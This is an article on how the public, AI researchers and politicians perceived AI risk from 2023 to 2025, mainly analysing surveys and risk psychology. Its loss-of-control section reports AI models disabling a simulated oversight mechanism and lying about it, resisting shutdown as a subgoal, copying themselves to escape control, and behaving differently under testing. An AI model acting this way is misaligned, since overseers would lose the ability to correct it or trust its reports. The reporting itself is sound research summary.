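# Public and political perception of AI risk, 2023 to 2025: expert warnings, optimistic commentary and their effects

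## The public argument over AI risk, 2023 to 2025

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe became a widespread public argument in 2023, within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Several of the field's most prominent scientists warned that more advanced systems might escape human control and, at worst, wipe out humanity. Other equally prominent scientists rejected the idea, and many investors, executives and politicians held that the benefits of AI far outweighed its dangers. Most people heard the argument secondhand, from headlines, podcasts and commentators.

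People discussed two kinds of danger, often in the same interview. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Immediate harms are those that AI causes now or will cause soon, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. A person can worry about both, but the evidence for them differs. Anyone can collect cases of AI-assisted fraud, but existential risk concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so the argument for it rests mostly on reasoning about how such systems would behave.

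### Why some researchers fear a loss of control

People feared losing control of AI before the technology existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces this fear to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

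The modern argument starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system changes to score higher. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out that the score usually misses some of what the developers intended. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often. Training also never covers every situation a system will meet later. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system with unintended goals like this "misaligned".

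A misaligned coin collector is harmless, so the argument needs a further step. MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* records how Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, explained that step at a conference in May 2023. He said that sooner or later someone will give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" whatever the final goal is. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose. A system could therefore resist being shut down without hating people or having any feelings at all.

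Bengio and colleagues describe future AI systems able to escape human control by gaining people's trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers and copying themselves across the world's servers, as computer worms already do. They also describe how people could lose control without any scheming by AI. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to hand it more and more decisions and check them less, because those that keep checking will lose to rivals that don't.

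The step from lost control to catastrophe is the least developed part of the case. In an earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio's panel acknowledged that researchers had described the pathways only "in broad strokes". The panel noted that computer viruses have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. Those who fear catastrophe prefer a comparison with other species, which humans have threatened by controlling the environment, without particularly intending to.

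The available direct evidence on loss of control comes largely from laboratories. In one test, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies of such behaviour and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase means that the evidence leans towards the danger but comes from artificial settings that may not resemble real use; it is not an estimate of probability. Three of the paper's six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on this risk, so a sceptic's bias is unlikely to explain the modest grade. However, the review covered systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation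 behind the most advanced models when it was published.

### What the optimists expect instead

The two camps disagree less about the benefits of AI than their public argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues write that well-managed AI could help cure diseases, raise living standards and protect ecosystems. Optimists expect those gains without a catastrophe, for different reasons. Some think AI systems will never be capable of causing one, while others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people but expected engineers to make them safe along the way, as they had done with the turbojet (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in two essays in 2023, treated slowing AI down as the real danger.

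Much depends on whether engineers will notice faults in time to correct them. Bengio and colleagues argue that advanced AI systems, unlike jet engines, might behave differently when they are being tested. By early 2026, models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests, although this does not show that they have dangerous goals. If that continues, good test results become weaker evidence of safety, which makes the turbojet comparison less convincing.

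Insiders often summarise their view of AI risk as p(doom), the probability they give that advanced AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who both answer "10%" may therefore be forecasting different things. The estimates also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%, while LeCun regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

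The 10% figure also means something different to the public than to researchers. Among researchers, it can express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Outsiders may therefore hear more precision in the figure than the speaker intended. Their reaction is not obviously mistaken, though, because even a rough guess of one in ten is startling when it comes from people who are building the technology.

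### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The first big public intervention came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In a single paragraph that covered both immediate harms and existential risk, the signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

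Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. Taylor put the number of prominent technologists and researchers behind the letter in March at 1,100; the total had passed 27,000 by early May and later reached 31,810. The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Nine days after publication, the organisers explained in Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already in use. The letter failed as a policy demand, since no leading laboratory paused, but it introduced the question to a great many people.

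Hinton had not signed. On 1 May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google after a decade there. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as wanting to "talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly and gave his age, 75, as another reason for leaving, so his resignation was not quite the protest against his employer that popular accounts describe.

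Hinton's new view of AI mattered more than his change of job. He had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. One reason was that many copies of the same model can share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. He worried about convincing fake images, lost jobs and the end of human dominance. He thought development was unlikely to stop, because companies and countries compete, and he admitted that he had no solution. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* also reports that he partly regretted the work that had made him famous.

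Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three of the companies building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Bill Gates. Meta's leaders did not sign.

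The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. It contains no mechanism, probability or policy. Bengio's panel noted in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that it does not explicitly mention loss of control, so readers cannot tell from a signature alone which danger the signatory had in mind.

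The public was already worried about AI when the statement was released. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which a majority of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. It also called for action on harms that people were already experiencing, including misinformation.

The demands became stronger in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

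### Three divergences

The public argument over AI risk from 2023 to 2025 involved three separate disagreements. The common account, that experts warned about AI and neither the public nor politicians took the warnings seriously enough, combines the three and gets one of them backwards.

Eminent scientists disagreed about AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio later warned of catastrophe, while LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". People who wanted to defer to the best-qualified expert had no obvious way to choose one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that such disagreement contributes to the public's conflicted view of AI. That is plausible, but the surveys he cites show only that the public is conflicted and do not isolate the scientists'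 disagreement as a cause.

Contrary to the usual account, the public was more worried about AI than AI specialists were. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that when both groups were asked the same question in 2024, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of specialists. The question didn't cover extinction, so a specialist could be excited about AI in daily life and still fear that it would cause extinction. Hinton and Bengio were leaders of their field but not typical of it, so the meaning of a headline about what "experts" think of AI depends heavily on whether it refers to a few famous researchers or the thousand or so who answered the survey.

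Government action also failed to match public worry. Governments held summits and the European Union passed an AI law, but the US Congress enacted no comprehensive AI legislation in these years, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI risks. Part of the reason is salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares or votes about, as distinct from how worried they say they are. Someone can tell a pollster that AI frightens them and then vote on the price of food, so a politician who understands both their worries and their priorities may do very little about AI. Disagreement over the direction of policy is a less promising explanation, at least in the United States, since McClain and colleagues found that most specialists, and most adults in both parties, feared too little regulation more than too much.

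## What surveys of experts and the public found

The figures of 51% for American adults and 15% for specialists come from two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, which asked both groups the same questions in the second half of 2024. Researchers call such a difference between two groups' answers to the same question about AI a perception gap. Evidence on extinction comes from other surveys, with different samples and wording, and people often misread their results.

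### Pew's comparison of specialists and the public

McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 members of the public from 12 to 18 August 2024. All were adults on a standing panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. The main advantage of this method, called probability sampling, is that people cannot volunteer, though they can still refuse. Of the panel members Pew invited, 91% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% if one also counts everybody who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew gives extra weight to groups with too few respondents. This can make up for a shortage of people without degrees, for example, but not for differences that nobody has measured.

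Finding the specialists was harder because no list of them existed. McClain and colleagues at Pew compiled one from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and emailed the 7,933 people whose addresses they could find. Very few replied at first. The team waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card, after testing that incentive on 400 people. By the end of October, 1,013 people had responded, roughly one in eight of those emailed.

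Pew Research Center counted people as experts if they had appeared at one of a list of conferences. The list included NeurIPS, a major machine learning research conference, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and a summit on language software in healthcare. Pew said it wanted people who work on business applications, social effects and ethics as well as on technical subjects. This is a sensible way to find people who know AI from their work, but it is less useful for judging existential risk, since a specialist in fraud detection may never have studied whether a far more capable system could escape human control. Pew also left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, so the figures describe only the people who replied.

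Even so, the gaps are too large to dismiss. The table combines the study's main results with some from one of its chapters, Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

| Answer | US adults | AI specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will affect the US positively over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will affect the US negatively over the next 20 years | 35% | 15% |
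| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will be good for the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
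| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public was most hopeful about medical care, but specialists were 40 points more hopeful. A third of adults expected good and bad effects in equal measure and 16% were unsure, so the 83% outside the 17% figure did not all expect harm. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 38% of both specialists and the public felt equally concerned and excited.

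Among the specialists, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Pew did not weight these answers, so a sample with more women would have shown a smaller gap between specialists and the public. A gap would have remained, because even the female specialists were about twice as likely as the average adult to expect a positive effect.

The two groups nearly agreed on some subjects. Only 11% of specialists and 9% of the public thought AI would be good for elections, and specialists were more likely to expect harm (61% against 50%). Seven in ten specialists and two-thirds of the public were highly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly worried about bias. Majorities of both wanted more personal control over AI and feared that regulation would be too weak. Despite their optimism about the technology, most specialists,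 like most of the public, doubted that the government or the companies would do their part. Specialists in universities were much more distrustful of companies than those in business (60% against 39%).

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more. Only 27% of adults said they did. Some of that gap probably exists because, as Yam pointed out, people don't always know when they are dealing with AI. She also reported that only 21% of the public thought people were making too big a deal of AI, while 36% thought they were making too little of it.

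### Researchers' estimates of extinction

Pew came closest to asking about catastrophe with its question on "major harm to humans". Of the specialists, 46% thought such harm unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. But respondents could take "major harm" to mean mass unemployment, war or extinction, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on existential risk.

The most widely quoted figures on extinction come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one version of the extinction question, Grace and colleagues asked how probable it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential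 Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

The gap between the median answer of 5% and the mean of 16.2% shows how divided the researchers were. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as extinction.

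That range probably reflects the wording of the question. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research organisation that ran the survey, there were four versions, and everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is reassuring about the order of magnitude, though a change of wording that doubles the median is not trivial.

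Newspapers simplified these findings. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article, describes headlines in early January 2024 reporting, in various wordings, that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, which people could survive, and presented the median of very widely spread answers as a shared opinion.

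Pew's optimistic specialists and these researchers can both be typical of the field, because the same person can expect AI to do mostly good and still see a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will do mostly good, a 25% chance that its effects will be mixed or bad but repairable, and a 5% chance of catastrophe. That researcher would answer "positive" when Pew asks about AI's effect on the country, and "5%" when Grace and colleagues ask for the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

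The time spans differ too. Pew asked about the next 20 years, while the question with the 5% median set no deadline, so a person could expect two good decades and fear what comes after them. Neither answer is enough to decide whether AI is worth the risk, because that depends on how much worse than other harms one thinks extinction is. Someone who thinks it is incomparably worse could expect AI's most likely effects to be positive and still want to stop it.

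The survey's sample looks fairly sound, since most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, according to the journal version of the paper. The answers are less solid. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, concluded that the contrast "makes no sense". He would take the 2047 answer seriously and use the 2116 answer only for comparison with other years. Since changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move a forecast by 69 years, the 5% probability of extinction from the same questionnaire should not be treated as a measurement, even though it held up better under rewording.

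The survey is also old by now, and researchers' opinions were already changing quickly when it was taken. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one they had given only a year before. They gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028, and by 2026 AI agents were often finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. The same people might no longer answer 5%, and there is no good basis for guessing whether their answer would be higher or lower.

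The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examined why researchers disagree and found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A researcher's 5% risk estimate may therefore be a considered forecast or a first reaction to an unfamiliar question, and the published median combines both kinds of answer.

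### American worry since 2021

Few surveys can show whether warnings changed public opinion, because that requires tracking opinion over time. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement provides one of the better series. The figures below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which added the most recent wave.

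| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans who were mostly concerned about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that this was "a notable shift in public opinion" for an eight-month period. Much of the increase seems to have come from people with mixed feelings, since their share fell by ten points while the excited share fell by five. The concerned share then stayed within two points for three years.

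The jump in Americans' concern about AI is real, but its cause is hard to identify. The December 2022 survey took place weeks after the release of ChatGPT. By the next one, in August 2023, Americans had seen the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, and many had tried a chatbot themselves. Comparing the two surveys can't separate the effects of these influences. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* does rule out the explanation that people became worried merely because they heard of AI for the first time. Nine in ten adults had heard of it by August 2023, but the share who had heard "a lot" was up by only seven points, to 33%. Concern rose by 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little.

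The group that had heard more about AI was the less worried of the two, the opposite of what one would expect if exposure to the public argument frightened people. But those who follow AI news closely often like technology to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that information reassures people either.

The national balance of concern and excitement about AI has not changed since 2023, even though podcasts, books and open letters multiplied and more people began using AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of adults were using chatbots by February 2026, up from a third in 2024. The flat trend makes it hard to argue that commentary after the summer of 2023, alarmed or optimistic, changed national opinion without evidence from some other measure.

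The question of whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has only three possible answers, so a person who was uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would choose "more concerned than excited" both times. Answers could also stay the same even if what people fear changes. Responses to other questions did shift. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026.

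The national figure also combines opposite trends in two age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, with a small dip in between. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Figures for age groups are based on fewer people and so vary more, but changes of 12 or 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Commentary, the job market or familiarity with AI might have contributed to either change. Familiarity can't fully explain them, though. Younger adults use chatbots much more than older ones, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

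Pew also found that 35% of adults in 2024 expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over 20 years, and that 40% in February 2026 expected a negative effect on society. Opinion may well have become more negative, but the change in wording from "the United States" to "society" could account for part of the difference.

### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The survey followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure.

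This 73% is a share of people, while the researchers' 5% is a probability, so comparing them does not show that the public thinks doom far more likely. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the wording of Quinnipiac's question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Because of the words "could potentially", respondents have to accept only that such a threat is possible. The question sets no deadline, and a threat to survival need not succeed. Concern also depends on how bad an outcome would be, not just how likely it is. A parent can be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand risk to a child, and a researcher who puts extinction at 5%, or at 1%, could truthfully answer "very concerned".

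Roser takes the result to show that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That seems fair if "a risk" means any risk at all, but the answers don't show whether the typical respondent had in mind a chance of one in three or one in ten thousand.

When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Only a third were more worried about loss of control, the danger at the centre of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings.

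The same poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Just 3% trusted them a lot. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was lower, at 59% in 2024 and still about six in ten in February 2026. Trust may have fallen suddenly over the following months, but a simpler explanation is that people trust the executives less than the firms, or that they set a higher bar for "trust" than for "confidence".

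### Britain

British polls show a similar jump in 2023. The polling company YouGov had for years asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov (2023) found that the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% shortly after the extinction statement. It was the only cause on the list to gain support in the 15 months after February 2022. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) remained well ahead.

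However, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. They seem to have changed their minds about what might cause human extinction without becoming more likely to expect it. In the same survey, 64% wanted the government to prepare contingency plans for threats from AI, up 20 points in a year. About as many wanted plans for meteorites. Few people expect a meteorite strike, so support for planning is a poor guide to how likely people think a disaster is.

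Most people also did not think first of extinction when they heard about AI. In the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, when the news was full of warnings, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society. These shares had hardly changed since the spring.

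In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17% found two years earlier, because the earlier survey made respondents pick the worst dangers from a list, while the 2025 survey asked about AI alone and let them say "somewhat concerned", as 45% did. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten of the UK public were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In 2026, then, Britons worried about AI's effect on wages and work at least as much as its threat to human survival.

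### How wording and sampling change the answer

In his article, Roser deliberately compared surveys that asked different questions, and included only those with probability samples. He chose five American surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

Surveys differ on how far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of respondents were negative, 9% were positive and 37% chose a middle answer. Gallup, which also offers a middle answer, found the same 9% positive. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said good and 55% said harm. The ratio of negative to positive views is therefore almost six to one in Pew's survey but only about three to two in Quinnipiac's. Both ratios are accurate, so people writing about public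 hostility to AI can choose the one that suits their argument. Pew's middle answer is probably the main reason for the difference, though the comparison isn't a clean test because Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about expected effects.

The Ipsos survey of October 2026 measured strength of feeling, which neither ratio captures. It found that 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Even among people who lean towards AI, few are enthusiastic about it.

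Question wording also changes slightly within surveys that look continuous. In 2021 Pew introduced its concern question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which probably sounds less alarming than "AI" does today. Pew treats all the waves as one trend, which is reasonable for a broad picture, but the exact difference between 2021 and later years deserves little weight.

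The answer format can also affect probability estimates. Grace and colleagues let researchers write in any number. Other surveys offer a set of ranges, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this difference among several reasons why its results are hard to compare with the researchers' 5%. People who don't know can easily pick a range such as 40–60%, whereas a blank box leaves them to come up with a figure themselves.

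Roser excluded opt-in panels, which anyone may join, usually for small rewards. Such panels can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Careless or dishonest respondents probably explain much of the gap, and they distort results most when a question concerns a rare or extreme opinion. YouGov's panels are also opt-in. Its British figures are weighted to resemble the population, and the comparison between 2022 and 2023 is probably sound because the method stayed the same, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

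## Why experts and the public weigh the same risks differently

Question wording can widen or narrow the gap between AI specialists and the public, but it can't explain why the two groups differ when they answer the same question. Psychologists had already spent decades studying similar disagreements between experts and lay people about nuclear power, pesticides and food additives.

### Expected deaths and dread

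In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts and several groups of lay people to judge how risky various activities and technologies were. The team found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of these. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

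When researchers asked lay people to estimate deaths, their answers roughly resembled the technical estimates, but they considered more than deaths when judging "risk". In Slovic's method, the psychometric model, people rate each hazard on many qualities, and researchers look for the qualities that correlate with high perceived risk. Dread was one of the most important. People fear a hazard more if it seems uncontrollable, if they can't choose whether to face it, and if it could kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity also matters, so a new hazard that is hard to observe and that scientists barely understand seems worse than an old one.

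Advanced AI has most of these qualities. Someone may know that car crashes kill over a million people a year and still fear AI more, because they think a small chance of losing everyone is worse than a steady toll that society can survive. Knowing the death figures helped the experts in Slovic's study, but experts have no such figures for existential risk.

### The affect heuristic

The risks and benefits of real technologies tend to rise together, if anything, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to see a technology as safer when it seems useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base both judgements on an overall feeling of liking or dislike, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic.

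If people judge both risk and benefit by how they feel about something, time pressure should strengthen the inverse link between the two judgments, because people have less time to consider them separately. Finucane and colleagues had 54 students in Western Australia rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The difference was in the expected direction but only borderline significant, which is unsurprising with so few students.

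A second experiment, with 213 students in Oregon, was more direct. Some read a short text about nuclear power's good safety record that didn't discuss its advantages. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Many individuals didn't react this way, though. Across all the texts and technologies, the information changed the rating it targeted in only half of the cases. In 45% of those cases, the other rating also changed as predicted.

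Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The pattern held, except that telling people a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither version proves that feelings are the cause. A participant might instead reason, for instance, that a government wouldn't regulate an industry so carefully unless the country needed it.

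A programmer who enjoys working with AI may come to think it safer than the evidence warrants, and an illustrator who resents AI images may come to think it more dangerous. Feelings can affect experts' judgment in the same way, so this heuristic can help explain the gap between experts and the public without showing which side is closer to the truth.

### How German researchers and the German public rated 71 scenarios

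Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied Slovic's approach to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 German adults, whom a panel company had selected to resemble the population, and 119 academics who work on AI. They found the academics through their own contacts and published email addresses. Of the academics, 93 were men and 77 lived in Germany. Only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

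Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they would consider it positive or negative. The last rating is the overall verdict in the table below. All scales run from −100 to +100, and each cell shows the researchers' average first and the public's second.

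| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 71 scenarios | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| creates many jobs | 16 / −31 | −21 / 29 | 60 / 2 | 44 / −5 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 / −18 | −13 / 15 | 6 / −20 | −9 / −28 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
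| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |

The researchers saw less risk and more benefit on average, although even their overall verdict was slightly negative. Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights which best reproduce people's verdicts from their other ratings. It produced one formula for each group:

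Researchers: verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit therefore counts about three times as much as risk for the researchers, but only about twice as much for the public. Suppose a researcher and a member of the public both rate the risk of AI at 80 and its benefit at 45. The researcher's verdict is −10.1 − 15.6 + 28.0, or about +2. The other person's is −3.6 − 28.9 + 31.6, or about −1. They reach opposite verdicts because the researcher gives benefit more weight relative to risk.

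However, the two verdicts are only three points apart on a 200-point scale, even though the example uses an unusually high risk rating to bring out the difference. The weights explain almost none of the gap between the groups. With the public's average ratings, the researchers' formula and the public's own both give a verdict of −20. The gap comes almost entirely from the ratings themselves, with the benefit ratings accounting for roughly three-quarters of it under either formula.

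For example, the two groups gave the scenario in which AI destroys many jobs nearly the same risk rating, 46 and 49. But the researchers saw some benefit in it and gave it an overall rating just above zero, while the public saw none and rated it −34. The researchers may have been thinking of higher productivity or of people no longer having to do dull work, but they weren't asked why. Only about 25 researchers rated each scenario, so these figures are rough.

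Brauner and colleagues put more stress on the weights and conclude that experts discount risk. Their appendix gives reason for caution about that conclusion. It repeats the analysis by comparing scenarios instead of people, and finds that risk counts almost equally in the two groups (−0.48 and −0.50). The formulas also assume that people consider risk and benefit before reaching a verdict, but if the affect heuristic is right, many people reach the verdict first.

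The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43, while researchers rated it at −81. (The paper's text describes the public as more negative about this scenario, but its own table shows the opposite.) Ordinary Germans can hardly mind extinction half as much as researchers do, so haste is a more likely explanation for the gap. The typical respondent gave 75 ratings and answered other questions in under ten minutes. Researchers were just as quick, but the panel members were paid about one euro and may have cared less. The study is better evidence of first reactions than of considered opinions, as Brauner and colleagues largely accept.

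### Trust, caution and personal use

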